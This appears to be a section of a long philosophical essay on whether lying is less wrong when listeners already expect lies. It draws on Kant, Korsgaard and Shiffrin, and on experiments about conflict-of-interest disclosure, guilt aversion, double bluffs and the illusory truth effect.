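### Whether a known liar can invite trust

Under these accounts, a distrustful listener is protected only if a known liar can still give his word. One might doubt that he can, because a dealer who is certain his customer won't believe him can hardly intend to give her a reason to believe him.

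Hinchman's full definition avoids the difficulty because it requires only that the speaker represent himself as having that intention and that the listener recognise that he is doing so. When a dealer known for lying says "You have my word, this car is sound," his customer understands what he is offering, which is why she turns it down. Similarly, a man who has broken every promise he ever made can still make another.

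A speaker makes no such offer when the words don't present him as vouching for them. The servant's "Madam is not at home" is a code, and a poker player who announces that he has a strong hand is making a move in the game. If his opponent complains afterwards, the poker player can reasonably ask what she expected, whereas "You never believed me anyway" is a poor answer to a buyer who comes back because the car's frame is bent.

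Customers can come to distrust a whole trade without its claims changing meaning in this way. Most customers may disbelieve dealers who call their cars sound, yet the dealers still present the claim as something a customer can hold them to, because a few customers still believe them. A dealer who wants to benefit from inviting customers to trust him has little ground for denying that he invited them.

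### Trusting a speaker about some things only

The third premise treats trust as all or nothing. Baier instead analyses it as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something she values. O'Neil likewise says that the honour in trust extends only as far as the trust does. His example is a man who trusts someone not to steal his laptop but does not trust that person to keep a secret.

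A buyer may distrust a dealer about a car's condition but trust him about its price. She pays a mechanic to inspect the car, but when the dealer says the price includes the registration fee, she believes him and signs. If he lied about both, only the lie about the fee betrays her trust. His reputation for dishonesty does not excuse that lie, because she trusted him about the price despite it.

The buyer may also distrust the trade but trust this dealer, perhaps because he once warned her mother not to buy a bad car. "Everyone knows that dealers lie" would then be a particularly bad excuse, since she has made an exception for him. O'Neil's account suggests that the dealer's lie would be a serious betrayal. O'Neil says that trust honours a person more when the truster believes he is more reliable, and the buyer believes this dealer will resist a temptation that she thinks most dealers give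 in to. O'Neil also notes that a person may be unable to tell whether a stranger trusts him unless she expects him to resist an obvious temptation. The temptation is obvious in a trade known for lying, so the dealer can hardly say that he did not realise she trusted him.

By contrast, the buyers whose confidence rose from 70% to 78% when a dealer said a car was sound had no opinion of this particular dealer. They used his statement as they might use a weather forecast. If the car turns out to be damaged, he has deceived them on several of the accounts already discussed, but on O'Neil's account he has not betrayed them, because they never honoured him with their trust.

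When a listener has some trust, expecting a lie may make the betrayal less serious without removing it. Millum says that a betrayal is worse if it shows more ill will, forces the listener to revise her view of the relationship more, occurs in a closer relationship or concerns something more important to her. A woman who learns that the man she has dated for three months is married may have to rethink everything about him, whereas she can easily forgive him for adding two inches to his height. If she had already suspected that he was married, she would have less to rethink. But suspicion does not make the subject of a lie less important to the listener, since a car buyer who distrusts the seller still needs working brakes.

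People can also trust someone whose statement they expect to be false. In another of Millum's examples, a man asks a friend before a job interview whether he looks nervous. The friend thinks he does but says nobody would notice. If the man trusts his friend to tell him what he needs to hear, the lie may not betray his trust, even if he guesses it is a lie.

### Honest speakers who meet distrust

Distrust may also wrong the speaker. Hinchman says that a man slights a woman who tells him the time if he gives her word no weight, unless he doubts something other than her, such as her watch, which he may have seen her unknowingly bang against a lamp-post. This exception does not cover an honest car dealer, because the buyer's doubt is about him, even though she bases it on what other dealers do. Hinchman adds that a slight need not be an insult, and it need not be a wrong either. A buyer who has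 never met this dealer, and knows how often dealers lie, is right to discount what he says.

The discount still costs the honest dealer $1,333 on each sound car in the earlier example, and dealers who pass off damaged cars as sound gain what he loses. He therefore has more reason to complain about the dealers who lie than about the buyers who protect themselves.

The car seller's position would be different if the buyer's distrust came from prejudice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves, and she thinks this wrongs him as someone who knows things. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves because of his race. She does not consider an innocent mistake about someone's reliability an injustice. The car buyer's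 distrust is unlike the jury's because people usually choose their trade, and a trade's record of lying is some evidence about its members.

The woman who laughed at Jackall's chemical manager falls somewhere between the two. She may have had good reason to doubt the industry's spokesmen, but he was repeating what her own newspaper said. Suspicion that starts from evidence can become prejudice if the listener stops checking it. Jason D'Cruz recommends "humble trust", which involves doubting one's own suspicions and taking care not to distrust people who deserve better. He holds that misplaced distrust dishonours an honest person, much as O'Neil holds that trust honours the person trusted.

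This does not mean that honest speakers have a right to be believed. O'Neil argues that nobody can decide to expect trustworthiness, and a buyer who forced herself to act on every dealer's word would lose money to the dishonest ones. An honest speaker can more reasonably ask the listener to look at his evidence. The woman at the party, for example, could have reread the article even though she could not have made herself trust the manager.

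## Why shared distrust may leave the wrong in place or make it worse

If a dealer's duty to tell buyers the truth does not come from their trust, he still has that duty when they distrust him. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant held a view of this kind, and he applied it even when the listener is another liar, who has the weakest claim to honesty.

### Kant on lying to a liar

In his ethics lectures of the 1770s, Kant said that someone who lies to a liar in return does him no wrong, but acts against the right of humanity, because people can form a society only if they can rely on what others say. His 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie* makes the same distinction. In its example, a murderer demands to know whether his intended victim is at home, and the householder has to answer yes or no. If the householder lies, he does not wrong the murderer, who is unjustly forcing him to speak.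 But he wrongs people in general, because he helps to undermine trust in statements, and rights based on contracts depend on that trust.

Kant's lectures were more lenient than his 1797 essay. Timmermann (2025), in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, traces how early modern writers distinguished wrongful lies from innocent untruths, a distinction that Kant adopted. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, quotes a passage from the lectures in which Kant says that strict truthfulness is often dangerous because people are malicious, so a person who cannot save himself by keeping silent may use a lie as "a weapon of defense". The essay allowed no such defence, and this conflict with the lectures is one reason Timmermann finds it hard to take the essay seriously.

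Even the lenient version does not excuse most car dealers who lie. A dealer who lies because other dealers lie is not defending himself against the buyer, who may have been honest with him.

Korsgaard also explains why a lie can wrong someone who sees through it. Following Kant, she tests whether the other person could possibly assent to what the speaker is doing. Suppose a man asks a woman for a loan and promises to repay it next week. She knows he won't, but gives him the money because she wants him to have it. Korsgaard argues that the woman hasn't accepted his promise. She has given him a present, and has either openly scorned the promise or pretended to believe it. Similarly, a buyer who ignores a dealer's assurance and takes the car at a discount has agreed to buy a car in unknown condition, which is not what the dealer offered.

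Korsgaard nevertheless thinks that people may lie to liars, because a liar tries to use their honesty as a tool and they need not submit to this. She also argues that lying to a murderer who hides his purpose passes Kant's test of whether everyone could do the same. Even if all householders lied to murderers, the lie would still fool him, because he thinks this householder takes him for an ordinary visitor. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025), on the Cambridge Blog, questions whether permission to lie should depend on the murderer's pretence, since in the traditional story he openly carries a weapon. Korsgaard concedes that murderers who announced their purpose might expect a lie, so lying to them would not work if everyone did it. Her argument from Kant's test is therefore least useful where everyone knows that speakers lie.

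She is also wary of people who deceive as a precaution. In one of her examples, a philanthropist pretends to be taking a survey to find people who meet his criteria for receiving money. She calls this underhanded, especially if he does it because he assumes that people would lie if he asked openly. On her reading of Kant, nobody should act on the assumption that others will behave badly.

### When other people's dishonesty changes the duty

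If honesty required the same conduct whatever other people did, dishonest people could exploit it. Tamar Schapiro offers Kantians a way around this problem in *Kantian Rigorism and Mitigating Circumstances* (2006). She holds that actions can be right or wrong in themselves and still become corrupted when circumstances are bad enough.

Two business partners, for example, might divide their profits by each reporting what he has earned. If one starts to hide income, the other's truthful reports no longer help divide the money fairly and only let the cheat see how much he can take. The honest partner then has good reason to stop reporting. It is less clear that he would be justified in reporting a false figure, since he could demand to see the books instead.

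Korsgaard reaches a similar position using the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for dealing with injustice. In bad conditions, she argues, an ideal becomes a goal to work towards, and people should choose the available option that comes closest to it. An honest dealer among liars might therefore say nothing about a car's condition, or campaign for compulsory inspections, before he considered lying.

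Even on these accounts, a speaker has to show that honesty no longer serves its purpose in the case at hand, and a trade's bad reputation is not enough to show that. Buyers who distrust dealers would still believe a dealer who admitted that a car was damaged, and the admission would save them thousands of dollars.

### Shiffrin's argument

Seana Shiffrin gives a fuller explanation of how a lie can be wrong whatever the listener thinks. She presented it in her book *Speech Matters* (2014) and restated it in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), a reply to eight critics. It runs roughly as follows:

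1. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so people depend on sincere speech to learn what others think.
2. They need this knowledge to develop as moral agents, to cooperate and to settle conflicts without force.
3. Everyone therefore has a duty to protect the conditions that make sincere speech reliable.
4. A liar acts on a principle that, as a public rule, would let people solemnly assert things whether or not they believed them. Listeners would then have no good reason to take an assertion as a sign of what the speaker believed.
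5. Lying is therefore wrong even if it misleads nobody.

Shiffrin uses the term "pure lie" for a lie that neither deceives anyone nor aims to. The student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows the truth tells a pure lie. Shiffrin thinks a pure lie is wrong for the same main reason as a successful lie.

She compares sincere speech to the white flag. An army that raises a white flag to lure its enemy into an ambush makes it harder for any soldier to surrender later. If the enemy has heard of this trick and stays where it is, the flag misleads nobody, but the army has still misused a signal that both sides may need to end the fighting. Shiffrin thinks that speech must likewise remain available as an "exit" from conflict (quoted in Simpson's 2015 review of *Speech Matters*). People who already distrust each other need such an exit most.

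### When speakers need not be truthful

Shiffrin holds that an untruth is not a lie if it is told in a "justified suspended context", where the usual presumption of truthfulness does not apply. According to the definition from her book that Hatzis (2019) quotes in *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm*, such a context must serve a valuable purpose that depends on suspending the presumption, and both the suspension and the reason for it must be publicly available. An actor may say that he has murdered the king, and a guest may praise a dull meal, because people can recognise theatre and hospitality and see what they are for.

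The murderer's case is a limited exception. Scanlon (2017), in *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech*, quotes her statement that the criminal's aim suspends the context "with respect to that information". The householder may say that his friend is out, because it would be unethical to help the murderer find the friend. But as Simpson explains, the householder may not invent an elaborate story or pretend to be on the murderer's side.

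Shiffrin holds that suspending the presumption always requires a "normatively justified reason". Jackall's executive offered only a prediction that people expect lies, which does not explain why speakers should be free to tell them. Poker players can give a better reason, since their game would be pointless if they had to reveal their cards. Car dealers can say only that lies help them sell damaged cars for more than they are worth.

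Shiffrin would not excuse a falsehood merely because it was predictable, as her discussion of puffery shows. Puffery is vague praise that the law lets advertisers use without evidence, on the theory that consumers will ignore it. She replies that its only purpose can be to catch consumers off guard. For example, she objects to letting the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's claim that its ratings are objective and independent if it does not believe this, particularly because outsiders cannot inspect its operations.

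Inflated references are harder to classify. Under Shiffrin's definition, a statement is a lie only if the context, objectively interpreted, presents it as something the speaker believes. Among people who know the inflated scale, a score is not presented this way. But outsiders cannot easily discover the scale, whereas anyone can recognise a theatre.

### Objections about trust and reciprocity

Hatzis thinks trust is more resilient than Shiffrin supposes. People tell and hear lies every day, yet they still form close relationships and learn to recognise sincerity. He adds that her suspended contexts cover much of social life. If falsehoods damaged trust so easily, the falsehoods she permits in those contexts would already have destroyed it.

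Shiffrin answers that lies give people less reason to trust each other, whether or not anybody notices, and that she is not predicting how much people will trust. She does think the appearance of resilience is fading, and mentions failures to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons as signs of distrust, but says her argument does not depend on this. Her answer meets the demand for evidence, but because it makes no prediction about trust, we cannot use it to work out how much harm a particular lie does.

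Simpson accepts that there is always some reason not to lie, but thinks an emergency can override it. Shiffrin believes communities can repair their relations with people who have used violence, and Simpson asks why they could not do the same with people who have used tricks.

Other critics asked why liars should benefit from a rule that they break. Micah Schwartzman suggested that if citizens owe each other honesty as part of a cooperative scheme, a liar may be a fair target for lies. Shiffrin replies that a duty and the remedy for breaking it need not match. An assault victim should call the police, and hit back only if necessary for self-protection. A citizen who fails to buy compulsory medical insurance might have to pay a fine, but should still get treatment. Shiffrin argues that a remedy should condemn the wrong and encourage the wrongdoer to do better, and that lying to a liar is itself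 immoral, damages other people's reasons for trust, and makes it harder to bring the liar back into honest relationships.

However, she concedes that if enough people break the rules, a reciprocal scheme may collapse and its members' obligations under it may "wither". Even if this has already happened in a town where dealers call every car sound, it may not excuse the dealers. The buyers did not cause the collapse, and Shiffrin says that the duty of sincerity also binds people who have no such reciprocal relationship. Her condemnation of puffery also weighs against excusing them, since the law already treats those words as meaningless.

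### Whether police officers may lie

A suspect may expect detectives to lie to him, and their lies may help solve a crime. Amanda Greene, in *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?* (2019), doubts that insincere practices necessarily make police work worse at gathering knowledge. She also questions whether Shiffrin's suspended contexts suit institutions at all, and argues that sincerity must sometimes give way to other valuable goals.

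Shiffrin replies that besides gathering information, officers explain the law to people on the street, mediate between neighbours and tell suspects about their rights. She thinks this work is necessary, even if it is secondary, because a force that citizens cannot trust has to rely mainly on coercion. She would allow a detective to withhold what evidence he has, but not to invent a witness.

If detectives often invent witnesses and suspects know it, a guilty man may dismiss a true statement that somebody saw him. An innocent man may also be doubtful when the same detective tells him he can have a free lawyer. Greene's position is stronger if suspects can tell which statements belong to the interrogation and which explain their rights. But a frightened suspect may not make that distinction, and the people who most need the explanation are likely to know least about how the police work.

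### How much harm one more lie does

The car dealer example shows how the harm of a lie changes as lying becomes more common. The earlier town has 70 sound cars worth $10,000 each and 30 damaged ones worth $4,000 each. If dealers call all the sound cars and *n* of the damaged ones sound, the chance that a car they call sound really is sound is 70 / (70 + *n*). The table gives the results for informed buyers who pay the average value of the cars called sound.

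| Damaged cars called sound | Chance that "sound" is true | Price of a car called sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $10,000 |
| 1 | 98.6% | $9,915 |
| 20 | 77.8% | $8,667 |
| 29 | 70.7% | $8,242 |
| 30 | 70.0% | $8,200 |

The first lie lowers the reliability of "sound" by 1.4 percentage points. The thirtieth, which is the last, lowers it by 0.7, so by this measure it does about half as much harm.

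The losses are still considerable. The first liar sells a $4,000 car for $9,915, a gain of $5,915, and each of the 70 sellers of sound cars loses about $85. The thirtieth liar gains $4,200. The sellers of sound cars pay $2,970 of this, and the 29 other liars pay the rest through lower prices.

No dealer can excuse his lie by saying it was only the thirtieth, since every other liar could say the same. If each accepted blame for only 0.7 points of damage, they would account for about 21 points in total. But their lies have lowered the reliability of "sound" by 30 points, so nobody would be responsible for nearly nine of those points.

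The calculation also assumes that all buyers know how often dealers lie. A buyer who believes whatever a dealer tells her pays $10,000 for a $4,000 car and loses $6,000, whether the dealer's lie is the only one in town or one of thirty.

### Reasons to think distrust makes lying worse

In the town where dealers call every car sound, a wary buyer will pay $8,200 whatever the dealer says. Only buyers who still believe the claim pay more because of it, an extra $1,800 each. They are likely to be newcomers, young people and others with nobody to warn them. A dealer who knows this is deliberately profiting from the people least able to protect themselves. His motive is worse than that of a liar in a trusting town, though he may have fewer victims.

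Lies also make it harder for honest speakers to be taken seriously. Shiffrin agrees with another of her critics, Christopher Mills, that people need a fair chance to make themselves understood, and she points out that a speaker can silence others without meaning to. An honest dealer can still say "sound", but he cannot assure anyone by saying it.

This silencing affects some messages more than others. If a chemical company with a bad reputation tells residents that their well is contaminated, they will probably believe it, because the company has little reason to invent the problem. If it truthfully tells them that the well is safe again, they may keep buying bottled water for years. Distrust mostly silences reassurance, and the residents bear part of the cost. (Some liars even profit from general doubt, because it helps them to dismiss accurate reports about themselves.)

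Distrust can also prevent a channel from recovering. If one of the thirty lying dealers starts to admit the damage, he gives up $4,200 on the sale, but the reliability of "sound" rises only from 70.0% to 70.7%. Announcing that he has reformed would not help, because a liar would say the same thing. But the general level of lying creates this obstacle, and one more lie adds little to it. The difficulty of repair is therefore a better argument for compulsory inspections than for blaming the latest liar more than the first.

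### Whether it is fair to expect honesty from one speaker alone

Distrust does reduce some of the harm from lies. Wary buyers offer less and pay for inspections, so the average lie changes their beliefs less. A speaker who joins a dishonest trade also faces pressures he did not create, and it can seem unfair to ask him to accept the disadvantage of being honest while his competitors lie.

The complaint is strongest in the referee's case. If readers discount every score, an honest score misleads them and harms a student who has done nothing wrong. An exaggerated score may then be the fairest one he can give her, at least if the form accepts only a number.

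A dealer with a damaged car has a weaker complaint. If he admits the damage, he receives $4,000 for a car worth $4,000. He gives up $4,200 that he could have gained only by passing the car off as sound. He may reasonably object that his rivals can use profits from lying to outbid him for stock and eventually drive him out of business. But his objection is to his rivals' conduct, and if he lies to keep up with them, his customers lose money.

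Both speakers may also have ways to protect themselves without lying. The dealer can offer an inspection. The referee, if he has room to write, can add that he uses the whole scale and that a 7 puts the student among the best fifth of her class. Some readers will doubt him, since an exaggerating referee could write the same thing, but he can reduce their doubts by describing work they can check, such as a thesis or a published article.

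## What warnings about human sources do to speakers and listeners

People who defend an expected lie often say that it misleads nobody. This is true only if listeners discount what they hear by about the right amount and speakers don't respond by exaggerating more. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions by warning listeners about a source, then measuring what the source says and what the listeners believe.

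### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

A broker who earns a commission on the fund he recommends has a conflict of interest. Regulators often require advisers to disclose such conflicts, on the theory that clients will be more careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this theory with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details.

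The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others, the advisers, examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers benefited from high guesses saw a note about the adviser's pay in large type under the advice.

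Advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. The advisers also wrote down their private estimates of each jar's value. Disclosure more than doubled the gap between these estimates and their advice, from $3.32 to $7.10.

Estimators who saw the note departed from the advice by about $2.50 more than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But the advice they received was $4 higher, and their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for those who did not see the note.

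Students in the coin study tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest guess. Because of this flaw, the researchers ran a second study with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high. The houses had sold for $190,384 on average.

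| Average per house | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Amount the estimator took off | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

This time, estimators who saw a disclosure clearly discounted the advice more, by about $14,000 compared with estimators who had no warning, but the advice they received was about $19,000 higher. It exceeded the real prices by about $64,000, and they subtracted only 40% of that excess. Their guesses were not significantly higher than those of unwarned estimators, but they earned significantly less.

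These estimators learned from the disclosure only that their advisers had a motive to exaggerate. Unlike the readers in Kartik's model of inflated references, they did not know how much the advisers exaggerated.

Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a disclosure. Advisers may expect listeners to discount their figure, so they raise it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Both motives lead to the same advice, so these results cannot show how much each contributes.

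### Whether the result holds up

The house study appeared in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Sunita Sah repeated it in 2019 and again found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice. Like Cain and colleagues, she found little or no sign that disclosure made estimators guess higher or less accurately. When she combined the two sets of results, she found that estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

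Medical Xpress (2014) reported an online experiment with 97 pairs in which advisers also gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. The advisers helped people guess how many dots were filled on a grid when those people could see only a small part of it. In a follow-up, about 63% of advisers chose to accept a conflict of interest when they could keep it secret, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging conflicts than by warning clients about them.

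Other experiments found that disclosure can make advice more honest. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, but increased it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advisers, and Koch and Schmidt found less when advisers could build a reputation.

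Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these favourable experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's study, for instance, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range. An adviser who named a figure outside it was plainly lying, and the listener often found out before the next round. A doctor who prescribes a drug from a company that pays him may sincerely think it is the best choice, and the patient may never learn otherwise. Cain is defending his own findings, but the distinction is sensible. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also found in a coin-jar experiment that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect.

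### Advice that people distrust but follow

Listeners can also follow advice they distrust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain say one cause is "insinuation anxiety", the fear that rejecting advice will look like an accusation.

In an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man offered more than 250 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards they could take the $5 or enter a lottery that paid less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although the passengers said they trusted him less.

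Some participants may have followed the adviser's recommendation as a favour to him, which would not be a mistake. But other experiments by the same researchers suggest that people felt pressure. When participants had to choose between two dice games in front of an adviser who had disclosed his conflict of interest, 88% took the worse game he recommended. After he left, they could change their minds, and only 50% kept that choice. Participants also followed bad advice less often if they learned about the conflict from somebody other than the adviser.

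A disclosure can even make the adviser seem more honest, because people may take it as a sign of candour. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser also told them the law required the disclosure.

Experts do not necessarily react to disclosures either. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, describe a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers, chosen at random, saw the authors' conflict declarations and others did not. Maderer (2019) reports in *Study* that the declarations changed neither the reviewers' recommendations nor their ratings of the research. Reviewers can at least examine a study's methods, whereas the coin guessers had little to go on except their adviser's word.

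### Guilt towards listeners who expect less

Moral licensing implies that warning a listener eases the speaker's conscience. The theory of guilt aversion offers a precise reason why it might. According to this theory, people feel guilty when they give someone less than they think that person expected:

guilt = θ × (what the speaker thinks the listener expected − what the listener got)

Here θ measures how sensitive the speaker is to guilt. The speaker feels no guilt if the listener gets at least as much as the speaker thinks she expected.

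Suppose a mechanic can save $100 by secretly fitting used brake pads instead of new ones. The job is worth $150 to the customer with used pads, and his θ is 0.8. If he thinks she expects a job worth $300, cheating her produces guilt equivalent to 0.8 × $150, or $120. This is more than he would save, so he fits new pads. If he thinks she has heard that mechanics cheat and expects a job worth only $200, his guilt falls to 0.8 × $50, or $40. This is less than he would save, so he fits used pads.

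Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found evidence for this theory in a laboratory game where one player had to trust another. Players who could send messages often made promises, and the researchers concluded that people tried to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun under double-blind conditions, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original. This suggests that being watched by the experimenters was not the only reason participants behaved well.

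But people may keep promises simply because they made them. In *Why do people keep their promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated this motive from the desire to meet a partner's expectations by switching some players' partners after they had exchanged promises. A player might then face someone who expected cooperation because of another person's promise. Vanberg found that changes in what players thought their partners expected could not explain why promises worked, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word.

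Later, Ederer and Stremitzer varied those expectations directly and found that promisors did respond to them. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (2018), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues accept both results as causal evidence. They point out that no earlier study had varied both promises and expectations in a way that separated their effects, and they propose a design that does.

If guilt about disappointing people keeps speakers honest, a trade's bad reputation makes its members feel freer to lie, because customers expect less of them. If people also care about keeping their word, a dealer who has promised to be honest has some reason to keep that promise even when the customer doesn't expect him to.

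### Expecting lies from the other side

Cramton and Dees think that negotiators often deceive because they expect the other side to do so. Tenbrunsel calls this idea defensive ethics and tested it in *Misrepresentation and expectations of misrepresentation in an ethical dilemma* (1998) by varying both parties' incentives in a negotiation.

When the other party had more to gain from lying, participants expected that party to lie more but did not lie more themselves. Their own incentives affected both how much they lied and how much they expected the other party to lie. Tenbrunsel concludes that people have "motivated expectations" about their opponents and that the evidence for defensive ethics is modest.

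So a negotiator who says he lied because he expected lies may have wanted to lie first and then persuaded himself that the other side would too. An adviser could likewise be assuming that her client will discount her advice because it is convenient to think so. The result comes from one study, though, and it does not show that people who have actually been lied to never lie in response.

### Deceiving by telling the truth

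A speaker who expects disbelief can also use the truth to mislead. Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, looked for this in a game with 285 pairs of players. The sender knew how much money each of two options would pay, and the receiver had to choose between them without knowing. Option A was better for the receiver and option B for the sender. The sender could say only that A would earn the receiver more or that B would.

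In one version, option A paid the sender €5 and the receiver €15, while option B reversed the amounts. Of the senders, 59% lied by saying that B was better for the receiver. Another 32% told the truth but said privately that they expected the receiver to choose B. The remaining 9% told the truth and expected the receiver to believe it.

Senders might tell the truth on principle even if they expect not to be believed, so Sutter ran the game again with 342 people in teams of two or three and filmed the senders' discussions. In the version with the €10 difference, 25% of teams lied, and another 67% told the truth but expected the receivers to choose B. Across all versions, 37 teams told the truth with this expectation, and in 34 of them, members said that they would earn more because the receivers would not believe them.

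The teams and the individuals tried to deceive about equally often when double bluffs are included. Counting only false statements would have made the teams look far more honest.

Most of the individual double bluffers probably misjudged their audience, since 74% of receivers in that version followed the message. Those senders told the truth, were believed and earned €5 instead of the €15 they had hoped for. Double bluffing also depends on there being only two options. If a dealer claims that one of ten cars is the best, a customer who disbelieves him cannot tell which of the other nine he wants her to avoid.

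### Politicians who dismiss true reports as fake

General distrust of a channel can help people who are truthfully accused through it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". They argued that a politician can more easily deny a real recording once people know that convincing fakes exist.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses attributed to the politicians. Some responses claimed that the story was fake and stressed how hard it is to know what to believe. Others blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

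Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They helped against written reports but did little against video. Readers of a written report have to trust the journalist, so doubt about journalists can weaken its effect. Viewers of a video can judge for themselves, at least while they still believe what they see. Denials may become more effective against video as convincing fakes become more common.

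The denials did not reduce participants' general trust in the media. But participants reacted to only one response in a survey, so the results cannot show what repeated denials do over several years.

### Estimates that follow a known manipulator

Warned listeners may still give a dishonest statement some weight because they find it hard to ignore. When an estimate drifts towards a number just mentioned, psychologists call this anchoring. Cain describes a mock trial in which the plaintiff's lawyer asked for damages of either $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The judge told jurors that the lawyers' figures were not evidence, but the median award was still $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one.

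Cain and Moore went further by telling some people that a source wanted to mislead them. They asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. One group read that the person who suggested it wanted an artificially high answer, and a second group read that the person wanted a low one. A third group read that the suggestion was random, and a fourth read that the person "may have been trying" to influence them in one direction or the other.

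Students who saw high suggestions still gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who saw low ones, and which of the four warnings they received made no significant difference. With about 28 students for each warning, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether warnings help. It does show that people can give higher answers even when they know about an attempt to push their answers up.

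### Whether understanding a statement means accepting it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed a deeper reason why warnings may fail. He took up Spinoza's view that people accept an idea as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. He attributed the opposing view, that people understand an idea before deciding whether to accept it, to Descartes. If Spinoza was right, a buyer briefly believes even a dealer she knows to be a liar, and she needs time and attention to reject what the dealer said.

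Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the proposal with invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "a monishna is a star". After each statement, participants saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone interrupted them and they had to press a button. In a later test, the interruptions hardly affected their memory for true statements. But they correctly identified only 35% of the false statements that had come with an interruption, compared with 55% of the other false statements, and they more often mistook the interrupted ones for true.

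In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had participants read crime reports containing false statements, which the participants knew were printed in red. Participants who had to search for digits while reading recommended about 11 years in prison if the false statements made the crime look worse, and about 6 years if they made it look less serious. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 and 6 years, respectively.

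Unlike most customers of a dishonest dealer, these readers knew which statements were false, and those who could concentrate mostly ignored them. The results suggest that knowing a statement is false protects people only if they can concentrate enough to use that knowledge.

Vorms, Harris and colleagues challenged Gilbert's explanation in *Plausibility Matters* (2022). They pointed out that facts about an unfamiliar language give people no basis for judgement, whereas most everyday claims sound more or less likely. In a preregistered study, they repeated the Hopi experiment but varied how plausible the statements were. When an interruption disrupted people's evaluation of implausible statements, people tended to remember those statements as false, rather than showing the bias towards truth that Gilbert had found.

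This is hard to reconcile with the view that people initially accept everything they understand. Plausibility seems to affect their judgement from the start, as it does in Bayesian models of testimony. People are still in danger of believing speakers they distrust, but the danger is narrower than Gilbert thought. A distracted buyer may believe a dealer's claim that a car had one previous owner, because that is plausible, but she is less likely to believe his claim that it will never need repairs.

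### Repeated statements from known liars

People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992), Begg, Anas and Farinacci tested whether people find a statement more believable after seeing it before, even when its source is a known liar. Participants studied statements from sources the researchers had identified as either truthful or lying, and later rated how true these and new statements seemed. They rated statements from lying sources as less true than those from truthful sources, but truer than statements they had never seen.

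The researchers explained this by two separate processes. People who remember that a liar made a claim can discount it. But the claim also feels familiar, and that feeling arises without effort and doesn't remind them who said it. As they forget the source, they stop discounting the claim, but it may still feel familiar. Henkel and Mattson (2011) found a similar pattern in five experiments with undergraduates, in which repetition made statements more believable whether the source was reliable or unreliable.

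A buyer may dismiss a dealer's claim that a model never rusts, then repeat it to a friend a month later as something she heard somewhere. Studies that measure belief only immediately after a warning will not detect this later effect.

Warnings can reduce the effect of repetition on belief if they come early enough. In most laboratory studies, participants first see a list of claims without any hint that some are false. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You Is True* (2020), Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz told some participants before they saw the list that half of the claims would be false. Repetition still increased these participants' belief, but by less than it did without the warning. Nadarevic and Aßfalg also found in 2017 that a warning explaining the effect reduced it without removing it.

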